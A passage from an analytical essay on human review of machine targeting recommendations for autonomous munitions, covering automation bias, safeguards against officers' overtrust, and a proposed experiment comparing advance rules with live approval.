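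AULA's "escalate" verdict sends officers the cases in which they are probably most likely to defer to the machine. Holbrook's volunteers who deferred had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. A vehicle under camouflage netting will leave many officers unsure, and they will then give more weight to the machine's assessment. It might help if the screen showed that the machine referred the case because its confidence was low.

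A more accurate machine won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen the machine get 200 cases right has less reason to look closely at the next one. The Patriot crews the Army trained to trust their system had a similar problem.

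Asking officers to answer before they see the machine's recommendation may not be enough to prevent overtrust. Volunteers in both the aircraft and the drone experiments did this, and many still changed their answers after receiving advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the recommendation, and cite evidence that such techniques reduce overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. A stronger safeguard would be to record the officer's first answer and block the strike unless it matches the machine's recommendation. This would prevent strikes that an officer approved only after seeing the machine's advice, but it would also mean missing some lawful targets.

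Officers also need evidence not already interpreted by the machine. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. An officer who receives only a label, a score and the classifier's own blurred image is in much the same position. With a second sensor, recent reports from the area and an up-to-date list of protected sites, the officer could check the advice. A clear account of how the system performed in tests would also help. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told their adviser had been extensively tested, but only 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

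These experiments don't establish how long a review should take. Seven or ten seconds may be enough to compare a tail with a picture, but it is too short to find out whether a clinic has opened nearby. Holbrook's unhurried volunteers showed that extra time also does little when there is nothing to examine. The officer should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell", and the munition should treat that answer as a refusal. The aircraft and drone experiments made people choose between two labels, so they don't show how often people would use that option.

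None of these experiments measured how judgment changes as the number of cases grows. If one officer supervises 40 munitions and each refers six cases an hour, the officer has 15 seconds per case with no breaks. A military could find a safer caseload by mixing in practice cases with known answers, some with wrong advice, and reducing the load when officers start to misjudge them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with images of fake weapons.

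### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared advance rules, live approval and a combination of the two on the same targeting cases. Terrucha and colleagues used the most similar design, in which volunteers played the same game either by programming an agent or by deciding live. But the game was about money, and nobody reviewed a machine's recommendations.

A useful experiment would recruit serving officers and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would write rules with help from a lawyer and an engineer, and software would apply those rules to recorded or simulated scenes. The second would see the scenes one at a time with a machine's recommendation and approve or refuse each strike. The third would write rules and also decide the cases that the rules referred to them. The scenes would include ordinary tanks as well as an armoured ambulance, a surrendering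 crew, an unlisted clinic and a ceasefire that begins after launch. Researchers would vary the time limit, the number of cases and whether the communications link worked, then count wrongful strikes and missed lawful targets.

The experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful strikes from 10% to 5%, researchers would need roughly 430 independent decisions per group on scenes where a strike would be wrong. If each officer judged 20 such scenes, each group would need at least 22 officers, and probably several times more, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. An experiment on people who write rules would need even more participants, because one bad rule can cause the same mistake in many scenes.

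The researchers should then show the rule-writers the same scenes and ask what they would have done. If a writer's answer differs from the rule's result, the rule did not reflect that person's judgment about the target. Neither supporters nor critics of advance judgment have measured how often this happens.
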